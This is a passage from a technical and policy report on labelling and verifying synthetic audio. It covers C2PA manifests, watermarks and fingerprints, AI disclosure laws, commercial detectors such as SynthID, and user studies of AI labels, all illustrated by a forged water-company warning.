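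| A valid manifest recovered from a repository, and a matching hash | The same, although the file had lost its manifest |
| A valid manifest recovered through a watermark, but a different hash | The audio carries the identifier of a recording that the company signed. It has changed since then, or someone copied the identifier |
| A valid manifest recovered through a fingerprint, but a different hash | The audio resembles a recording that the company signed, but is not the same file |
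| No manifest | Nothing about who issued it or whether it has changed |

After a hash mismatch, a validator can still show everything the company signed about its original, including the date and any use of AI, but not what caused the mismatch.

A platform can restore the match by signing its own manifest. It would check the company's file, re-encode it, and list the original as the parent of the new version. The new hard binding would then match the copy that listeners receive. The standard accommodates harmless edits mainly in this way, and Young and colleagues encourage platforms to explore it. This method needs no fingerprint threshold, but listeners must trust the platform's statement that it only re-encoded the file.

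### How a manifest declares AI-generated speech

Each action in a manifest can state its source type. C2PA uses a vocabulary from the International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for news media:

- One value means that a trained model created the whole recording without existing media as its main input. The water company would use this for its synthetic announcement.
- Another means that someone used generative AI to alter or enhance existing material, such as a human announcer's recording.
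- A third covers a composite with at least one AI-generated element.
- A separate value records edits by a person.

The issuer can add an AI disclosure assertion, in which only the type of model is required. The issuer may also name the model and say how closely a person supervised it, for instance that a prompt guided the output. The manifest can include the prompt, though C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information.

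For a partial edit, the manifest can mark the affected time range. In C2PA's audio example, AI has replaced a vocal phrase between 68 and 72 seconds. An issuer can also specify the track, so that a listener knows whether the voice or the background music was changed. If a radio documentary includes ten seconds of synthetic speech, the producer can list that clip as a separate component with its own source type.

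Young and colleagues describe an attack that makes these details important. Someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool correctly watermarks the result, and a checker that reads only the watermark then labels the whole photograph as AI-generated. An equivalent attack on audio would regenerate one breath in a real recording of a politician. A manifest that marks only that breath lets listeners see how little changed.

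However, marking the region is optional because some editing tools don't keep track of exact regions, though C2PA recommends it where the tool can record it. The times refer to positions in the signed file, so if a radio station quotes eight seconds from the middle, software must work out where in that file the excerpt came from before it can apply the labels.

All of this depends on the signer's honesty. A signer can describe synthetic speech as human work, as in the contradictory image manifests that Nemecek and colleagues made. If someone later changes a word in the announcement without signing the edit, the recovered manifest won't record the change.

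### The case for three pillars

Collomosse and Parsons, both at Adobe, call signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints the "three pillars" of provenance. They argue that each makes up for a weakness in the others, because a watermark leads back to metadata that a platform has stripped, and a fingerprint can expose a watermark that a forger has moved to other content.

Their argument assumes a fingerprint that stays the same under routine processing but changes when an edit alters the content. They trained an image network to do this on examples of both kinds of change. A second network then compares each candidate with the query image, a step they found essential for avoiding false matches on a large scale.

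The case is weaker for audio. The image watermark in their example carries 100 bits, of which 28 go to error correction. The remaining 72 can represent about $5 \times 10^{21}$ identifiers, far more than AudioSeal's 16 bits can. The audio fingerprint in *SpeechVerifier* was trained similarly, yet it barely changed when "guilty" replaced "innocent", so a cross-check that relied on it could miss a changed word.

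### Two routes to high confidence

Young and colleagues asked which combinations of manifest, watermark and fingerprint results justify a confident answer. They considered media that a secure online service had created, signed, watermarked and fingerprinted, and listed what a validator might find after various attacks and errors. The manifest could be intact, mismatched or missing, and the watermark and fingerprint each had five possible results. The team identified 60 combinations that could occur.

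Twenty of these gave high confidence, through just two routes:

- The file contains a valid manifest, and its hash matches the media.
- The watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in that manifest matches the media.

Microsoft's shorter summary says that high-confidence validation is possible when a watermark is linked to a manifest. The full report explains that the watermark is only used to find the manifest, and that the confidence comes from matching hashes. If the hashes differ, confidence is low even when the watermark is perfectly readable.

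This condition is severe for audio. The watermark route works if a platform removes the manifest but leaves the encoded sound unchanged. If the platform converts the announcement to a different AAC bitrate, the hash no longer matches. The main practical advantage of an audio watermark is that it survives this kind of processing, but none of the processed copies would qualify.

Young and colleagues give fingerprint matches their lowest confidence rating because unrelated files can share a fingerprint. They do so even when the fingerprint leads to a manifest whose hash matches the file. Caution makes sense when the hash differs, but the rating is hard to justify when it matches, because a matching cryptographic hash proves the same thing however the software found the manifest. A repository could even use a hash as the search key for unchanged files, and C2PA's list of fingerprints includes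 one cryptographic hash.

The analysis consists of reasoned judgements about possible outcomes and does not measure how often each occurs. It also assumes a reliable list of trusted signers. If a validator accepts a revoked certificate, as Golaszewski and colleagues found can happen, a matching hash can lead to high confidence in a forgery.

### Recovery and confidence

The October 2026 benchmark seems to favour the opposite method. On the same processed recordings, Chromaprint led to the right item far more often than AudioSeal did. The two findings are compatible because they answer different questions:

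$$\begin{aligned}
\text{recovery} &= P(\text{right manifest found} \mid \text{copy of a registered recording}),\\
\text{confidence} &= P(\text{audio unchanged} \mid \text{check passed}).
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose that 1,000 copies of the announcement circulate. Fifty are identical to the signed file, 850 are faithful re-encodings, and 100 have a changed word. A fingerprint that works on 70% of each group will recover the manifest for 700 copies, 70 of which have a changed word. That is one in ten, the same proportion as among all 1,000 copies.

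A hash check accepts only the 50 identical copies, none of which has a changed word. It therefore gives nearly complete confidence about a twentieth of the copies and doesn't help with the rest. The fingerprint finds the signed record for most copies but doesn't show the listener whether the wording has changed.

Recovery is still useful because someone who hears "until Tuesday" could use the recovered manifest to find the company and check the date on its website. Recommendations differ on what to show the public. Collomosse and Parsons would display a recovered manifest beside the content once a fingerprint check has passed, to help viewers make their own judgement. Young and colleagues recommend that public validators consider showing only high-confidence results and keep weaker signals for forensic investigators.

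Each policy has a drawback for the water company. Showing every recovered manifest would put the company's name beside the "Tuesday" version if the fingerprint did not detect the change. Showing only hash matches would leave most faithful copies unlabelled, unless platforms signed what they re-encoded. Young and colleagues allow weaker results if the display clearly separates them from strong ones. For audio, that would mean wording such as "resembles a recording issued by the water company" instead of "verified".

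### What the law requires

AI laws mostly address whether AI made the audio, a narrower question than whether the water company issued the announcement or whether anyone has altered it.

#### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Software must be able to detect the output as artificially generated or manipulated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify a technique or set a threshold for any of these requirements.

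An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duty until 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August. That date has passed, so the duty now covers older systems too. Providers who do not comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The Act requires only disclosure of AI origin. "Manipulated" refers to manipulation by AI, not to changes after publication. The provider of the speech generator must make this disclosure, and an "AI-generated" mark is enough, even if it doesn't name the water company. If someone later cuts the word "not" from the warning and the mark survives, the mark is still correct. If a human announcer reads the warning, Article 50(2) requires no mark.

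The EU planned a code of practice to show providers how to comply. The first draft, from December 2025, called for several layers of marking, including signed metadata and an inaudible watermark, because no single technique was sufficient. The signed metadata could also support attribution and integrity, but the code's purpose is to help people recognise AI output.

#### California

California's AI Transparency Act goes further towards attribution. Young and colleagues describe the law as it stood in January 2026, with its first duties due to begin that August. Providers of generative AI must give their output a hidden disclosure that includes the provider's name, the system version and the creation date. They must also offer users a visible or audible disclosure and give the public a free tool for checking content from their systems.

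The hidden disclosure attributes audio to the company that runs the speech model. It would not identify the water company as the issuer or show whether the words have changed.

From January 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and show users what it contains about AI use or the recording device. They must also keep the data and any digital signature where technically feasible. This helps issuers who sign their audio, because platforms tend to strip manifests, but platforms can still re-encode the audio. From 2028, manufacturers of new cameras and audio recorders must let users add provenance data to what they capture.

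The law requires disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues think this can't be achieved against skilled attackers. They also worry that platforms might display any metadata in a recognised format, including unsigned fields that anyone can edit, which would make a false date look official.

#### China

China's rules on "deep synthesis" require providers to mark AI-generated or AI-edited content, keep logs, and add a conspicuous label if the content could mislead the public. Nobody may delete, alter or hide the labels. More detailed labelling measures, in effect since September 2025, require an audible or visible notice for synthetic speech and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The hidden label must contain the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks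 but do not require them.

These rules are mainly about disclosure too. The logs and reference numbers could help the authorities trace a recording to the service that made it, which is a form of attribution. The ban on tampering covers only the labels, so an editor who replaced "Friday" with "Tuesday" in the speech and left every label alone would comply with it.

#### Rules for publishers

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, likewise requires providers to tell users when AI has produced a voice that is hard to distinguish from a real one. India proposed in 2025 that a label should cover a tenth of a synthetic recording's duration, which would be three seconds of the water company's announcement.

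A few proposals come closer to what the company's listeners need. Young and colleagues mention bills that would require state agencies to attach provenance information to all the media they publish, whether or not AI was involved. A public water utility covered by such a law would have to state the origin of its warnings, including those read by a human announcer.

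## Deployed services and the people who read their labels

By December 2026, several companies that sell speech and music generators were marking their output and letting outsiders check for the marks. A positive result usually means that a particular company's tools produced some of the audio. The water company's listeners can't learn from it who published the recording or whether anyone later changed the words.

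### One watermark, three checkers

Google, OpenAI and the synthetic voice company ElevenLabs all use SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark that hides a signal in the frequency components of the sound. By May 2026, Google had counted 60,000 years of marked audio, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026).

In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, Kohli (2026) announced on 7 October that Google was opening its SynthID Detector to the public. Before that, only selected testers could use the website. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, had directed everyone else to Google's Gemini app to check images or videos. The detector reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. In *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, Simons (2026) expects Apple to join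 soon.

For audio, the detector flags the stretches that contain a mark. If a human announcer had recorded the tap-water warning and a forger had replaced "Friday" with a marked synthetic "Tuesday", the detector might flag that half second, a useful clue to tampering. But the company's own announcement is entirely synthetic, so a marked "Tuesday" would not stand out. Like WaveVerify's locator, the detector would also miss a deleted "not".

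Rijo found no accuracy rates in the detector's documentation. Google's researchers had earlier reported that a version of SynthID for images caught 99.72% of marked files and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones, but those figures don't apply to audio. People make about a million SynthID checks a day across all media. If every file were unmarked, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce about a thousand wrong results daily.

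OpenAI added SynthID to its audio on 31 July 2026, according to an update to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The company's public checker accepts audio and looks for both SynthID watermarks and C2PA manifests. However, OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, lists C2PA results only for images. An audio file gets a single SynthID result, "detected" or "not_detected", sometimes with the model name and time of generation.

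The developers' interface accepts clips of up to 60 seconds. The thirty-second announcement fits, but a journalist with an hour of radio would need at least sixty uploads. OpenAI also tells developers not to infer an account or an individual creator from a result, which rules out using the result to identify the issuer.

ElevenLabs began adding SynthID in June 2026, starting with speech made by free users, and planned to cover all its audio products during July. In *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher says that the marks survive trimming, speed changes and format conversion, and that nobody can copy them onto audio that ElevenLabs did not generate, but gives no measurements. The claim about copying especially needs an outside test, because more than half of AudioSeal's marks still verified after being moved to other speech in the experiments for *KeyBound*. Each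 ElevenLabs file gets its own pattern, which may make copying harder.

ElevenLabs' *Audio detector* combines provenance with detection. It first looks for a watermark and, if it finds none, runs a classifier that judges from the sound whether ElevenLabs made the recording. A positive result can come from either method, but the two deserve different amounts of trust. For unmodified files, ElevenLabs reports that 99% of the recordings the classifier flags come from ElevenLabs (precision) and that the classifier finds 80% of all ElevenLabs recordings (recall).

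That precision would be lower where ElevenLabs audio is rare. If half of the test files came from ElevenLabs, but only one in a hundred recordings on a platform did, about half of the classifier's flags on that platform would be wrong at the same error rates.

Google, OpenAI and ElevenLabs share a watermark technology, but their checkers are only partly compatible. Google's detector reads OpenAI's marks. ElevenLabs' help page *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* says that Google's tools cannot yet read the marks in ElevenLabs audio. ElevenLabs' own tool reads only its own marks. Someone with a suspicious voice message would have to guess which company's generator made it or try several websites.

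### Mistral's two marks and Suno's plans

On 2 December 2026, the French AI company Mistral introduced two independent marks, a watermark and signed C2PA metadata, in its announcement *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*. The announcement describes the watermark as a statistical signal in the tokens a model generates, and discusses detecting it only in text.

KIberblick's *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* (2026), a German article based on Mistral's documentation, reports that Mistral also watermarks generated speech and that WAV and MP3 files can carry the metadata. It gives no figures for how well the speech watermark survives compression.

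Mistral always marks audio made in Vibe, its own assistant, but the marks are off by default for developers who build products on its programming interface. If the water company's contractor used that interface for a telephone information service, the announcements would be unmarked unless the software turned on watermarking in every request.

Customers who run the models on their own computers can also add marks, and they sign with their own certificates. This arrangement comes closest to what the water company needs. If the certificate named the water company, the signature would attribute the file to the company that issued the warning instead of the one that built the model. The manifest's hard binding would also support integrity, at least until a platform re-encoded the file.

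Mistral is not on C2PA's trust list, so KIberblick warns that other companies' validators may display the signatures Mistral makes itself as "untrusted". A listener who saw that word would probably suspect a fake, even if the signature was valid.

Suno, which generates songs, plans to label them for a different audience. In August 2026, its chief executive promised watermarks and fingerprints "in the coming weeks" to help Suno and music distribution platforms combat fraud and misuse (Shulman, 2026, *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*). Shulman did not mention a tool that the public could use to check songs, and argued that artists and platforms should decide what to disclose. A distributor might therefore know that a song came from Suno when the listener does not.

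| Company | Marks on its audio | Who can check | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID | Anyone who signs in, but not in bulk | Only that a supported signal is present, and where |
| OpenAI | SynthID | Anyone, on a website; developers, through their own software | Only that a supported signal is present, sometimes with the model and time |
| ElevenLabs | SynthID; the company also uses C2PA | Signed-in users | That ElevenLabs generated the audio, with weaker evidence if only the classifier responded |
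| Mistral | Watermark and C2PA metadata | Anyone, without an account | From the watermark, only that a supported signal is present; from a valid manifest with a matching hash, attribution to the signer and integrity since signing |
| Suno | Watermark and fingerprint, as announced in August 2026 | Distribution platforms | That the song came from Suno |

Only the manifest in Mistral's row can support both attribution and integrity as the water company's listeners would understand them, but it is also the mark a platform is most likely to strip.

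### Why a missing signal proves little

A checker may find no mark in synthetic audio for several reasons. The generator may belong to a company that the checker doesn't cover, or the developer may have left marking switched off. Compression or editing may have damaged the mark. The recording may also be too old. ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* confirms that audio the company generated before June 2026 has no SynthID mark. Listeners usually can't tell when a clip was generated, so even knowing exactly when marking began is little help.

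Speechify's API lets developers check audio for the company's own watermark. In the documentation, Speechify advises them to "Read the answer in one direction only". The detector also needs at least three seconds of clear speech, so a forged "Tuesday" lasting half a second would be far too short to check.

A short calculation shows how much a clean result should change a listener's mind. Let $a$ be the share of recordings that are synthetic and $r$ the share of synthetic recordings in which the checker finds a mark. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore,

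$$P(\text{synthetic} \mid \text{no signal}) = \frac{a(1-r)}{a(1-r) + (1-a)}.$$

Suppose 30% of the recordings in circulation are synthetic, half of those come from generators the checker covers, and 80% of their marks survive. Then $r$ is 0.4, and a clean result lowers the chance that a recording is synthetic from 30% to about 20%.

For deliberate fraud, a missing signal lowers the chance even less. Someone who wants to impersonate the water company can choose a generator that adds no marks, so $r$ for such recordings may be close to zero. The listener would then learn almost nothing from the result, and a label such as "no AI detected" would be misleading. OpenAI warns developers not to treat a missing signal as proof that a human made the content.

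Google's detector also responds to audio that AI has only edited, so it could flag a genuine interview that someone had cleaned up with a tool that adds watermarks.

### What happens between the checker and the feed

Most people will never upload a recording to a checker, so they depend on platforms to read the marks and show labels. *Signals of Provenance* (Ide, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of three platforms. TikTok applied labels automatically when it found Content Credentials or when its own tools detected AI. YouTube relied mainly on creators to disclose their use of AI, but could add a label if they didn't. Meta labelled content automatically when it found an embedded signal, and admitted that it could not detect AI-generated audio or video without one.

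Automatic labels work only if the signal is still present when the platform checks for it. Laboratory benchmarks are a poor guide to whether it will be, because researchers can use them to test whether MP3 compression or resampling destroys a watermark, but not to find out which of these a messaging app currently applies to voice messages.

Measuring how often recordings lose their marks in an app takes a field test. Someone has to send marked recordings through the app, save them at the other end and run the checkers on the copies. They also need to record the date and the app's version, because a platform can change its codec without announcing it. If only twenty marked clips were tested and all survived, the true loss rate could still be as high as 14%, even if the app treated every clip independently. Tests on images can't replace tests on audio, since an app that preserves a photograph's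 metadata might still convert every voice message to Opus.

If the checker finds no watermark in the saved copy, a field test cannot show whether the codec, a volume adjustment or noise suppression removed it. To find the cause, someone has to reproduce each step in the laboratory.

The companies' usage figures can't replace either kind of test. A million checks a day shows that people want the service, but nobody outside the companies knows how many of those files contained a mark, so the figure can't be used to work out how often the detector misses a mark or reports one that isn't there. Watching real services, however, exposes problems that no benchmark would find, such as an ElevenLabs watermark that Google's detector can't read, or a developer who never switched marking on.

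### What people do with labels

Ide and colleagues interviewed 15 sighted people and 13 who were blind or had low vision to learn how they used labels that disclose AI, and what made those labels hard to use. Participants shared their screens and explored images, videos and audio that the researchers had chosen from platforms such as YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

People in both groups often overlooked the platforms' labels. They paid more attention to titles, descriptions, hashtags and other users' comments, partly because these were more visible and familiar. YouTube put its label in the video description, while Instagram showed one under the creator's name or behind a three-dot menu. Viewers who never opened that menu would miss a label placed there, even if it was based on a watermark or signed manifest.

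Anyone can write the text that people read most, which is a problem for provenance systems. A stranger could title a forged warning "Official announcement from your water company", and residents might notice that title before a platform's label.

Participants also judged voices by ear, listening for a flat tone, unusual pitch or missing breaths. Some distrusted voices that sounded too perfect. Earlier research that Ide and colleagues review suggests such judgements are unreliable, and that people wrongly take an accent or background noise as a sign of a human speaker. The blind and low-vision participants had to rely more on these cues because they could not look for odd faces or distorted movement.

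The interviews are good evidence of how people can miss a label, but 28 participants are too few to estimate how many do. The interviews also focused on AI labels, so they do not show whether a listener would take "issued by the water company" to mean "unaltered", the confusion that matters most for a system that separates attribution from integrity.

Earlier work cited by Ide and colleagues provides some evidence that people often treat provenance information as a sign that the content is truthful, and confuse the credibility of the record with the credibility of the media. A resident who saw "verified" beside the announcement might conclude that the company had tested the right reservoir.

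An "AI-generated" label could cause the opposite mistake. The label would be accurate on the company's genuine warning, which uses a synthetic voice, but a resident who associates AI with deception might ignore the warning and drink the water. Showing the issuer's name next to the label would probably reduce this risk, and a test with real announcements could measure by how much. The test should ask people separately who issued the recording, whether it had changed and whether it was true, because answers to a single question about trust wouldn't distinguish between the three.

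### Labels for sound without a screen

All of this assumes that the listener can see a label. People hear recordings on the radio, over the telephone, through smart speakers and while driving, when they can't easily see a small icon. A voice message arrives on a screen, but the recipient may play it with the phone in a pocket.

Screen readers, which read on-screen text aloud, make labels only partly accessible to blind listeners. Ide and colleagues found that poorly accessible interfaces made existing labels particularly hard for blind and low-vision participants to use. They also cite a study in which misinformation warnings on several platforms were ineffective for 72.4% of visually impaired users. Even when a label is well designed, the screen reader's speech competes with the recording for the listener's attention.

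The issuer could add a spoken notice instead, such as "This is a synthetic voice from your water company". Everyone would hear it, including people listening on an old telephone. However, an editor can cut the notice, and the radio station's eight-second excerpt would probably leave it out. A forger can also include the same notice in a fake recording. Repeating the notice throughout would help with excerpts but would make an urgent warning longer and more tiresome.

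If the issuer is honest, a spoken notice tells listeners that the voice is AI-generated, but anyone who wants evidence still needs the watermark and manifest. Playback software could check these and read a short result aloud before the clip begins. That would work for a smart speaker that has the file, but not for a broadcast already playing in the room.

### Music labels based on declarations

In July 2026, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and seven other organisations proposed two voluntary labels for music tracks, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted". The labels are meant to separate recordings made wholly by AI from those in which human artists used it in limited ways (RIAA, *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program To Distinguish Generative AI*, 2026).

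That distinction would be hard to draw from a watermark. If a singer recorded a new vocal over a backing track from Suno, the backing might still contain Suno's mark, but the mark would not show how much of the song a person had made. The artist knows how much and can declare it. A declaration can also cover tools that add no watermark, and it doesn't depend on a mark surviving compression.

But an artist who wants to pass as human can leave the label off. In the same announcement, the association cited the streaming service Deezer's April report that 44% of the new music it received was AI-generated. If artists declared half of those tracks and never mislabelled a human one, the formula for missing signals gives a 28% chance that an unlabelled track is AI-generated. If they declared 90%, the chance would be about 7%. Voluntary labels are therefore most useful when nearly everyone cooperates,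 but people running fraudulent accounts have the strongest reason not to.

Spotify has added a label that applies to the performer. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) describes labels for "AI Personas", whose music appears in a listener's feed only if the listener follows or searches for them. Spotify also plans to let listeners report profiles they suspect are AI-generated. A year earlier, The Velvet Sundown, an AI project that posed as a human band, had gained millions of streams within weeks. A profile label addresses that deception, but it would not show which parts of a human singer's track came from a generator.

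Watermarks could make both kinds of label harder to evade. If a distributor found Suno's watermark in a track that arrived with no AI label, it could ask the artist to explain before releasing the song. The artist might have a good explanation, such as a short generated sample in an otherwise human recording. This check would miss tracks from generators that add no watermark.
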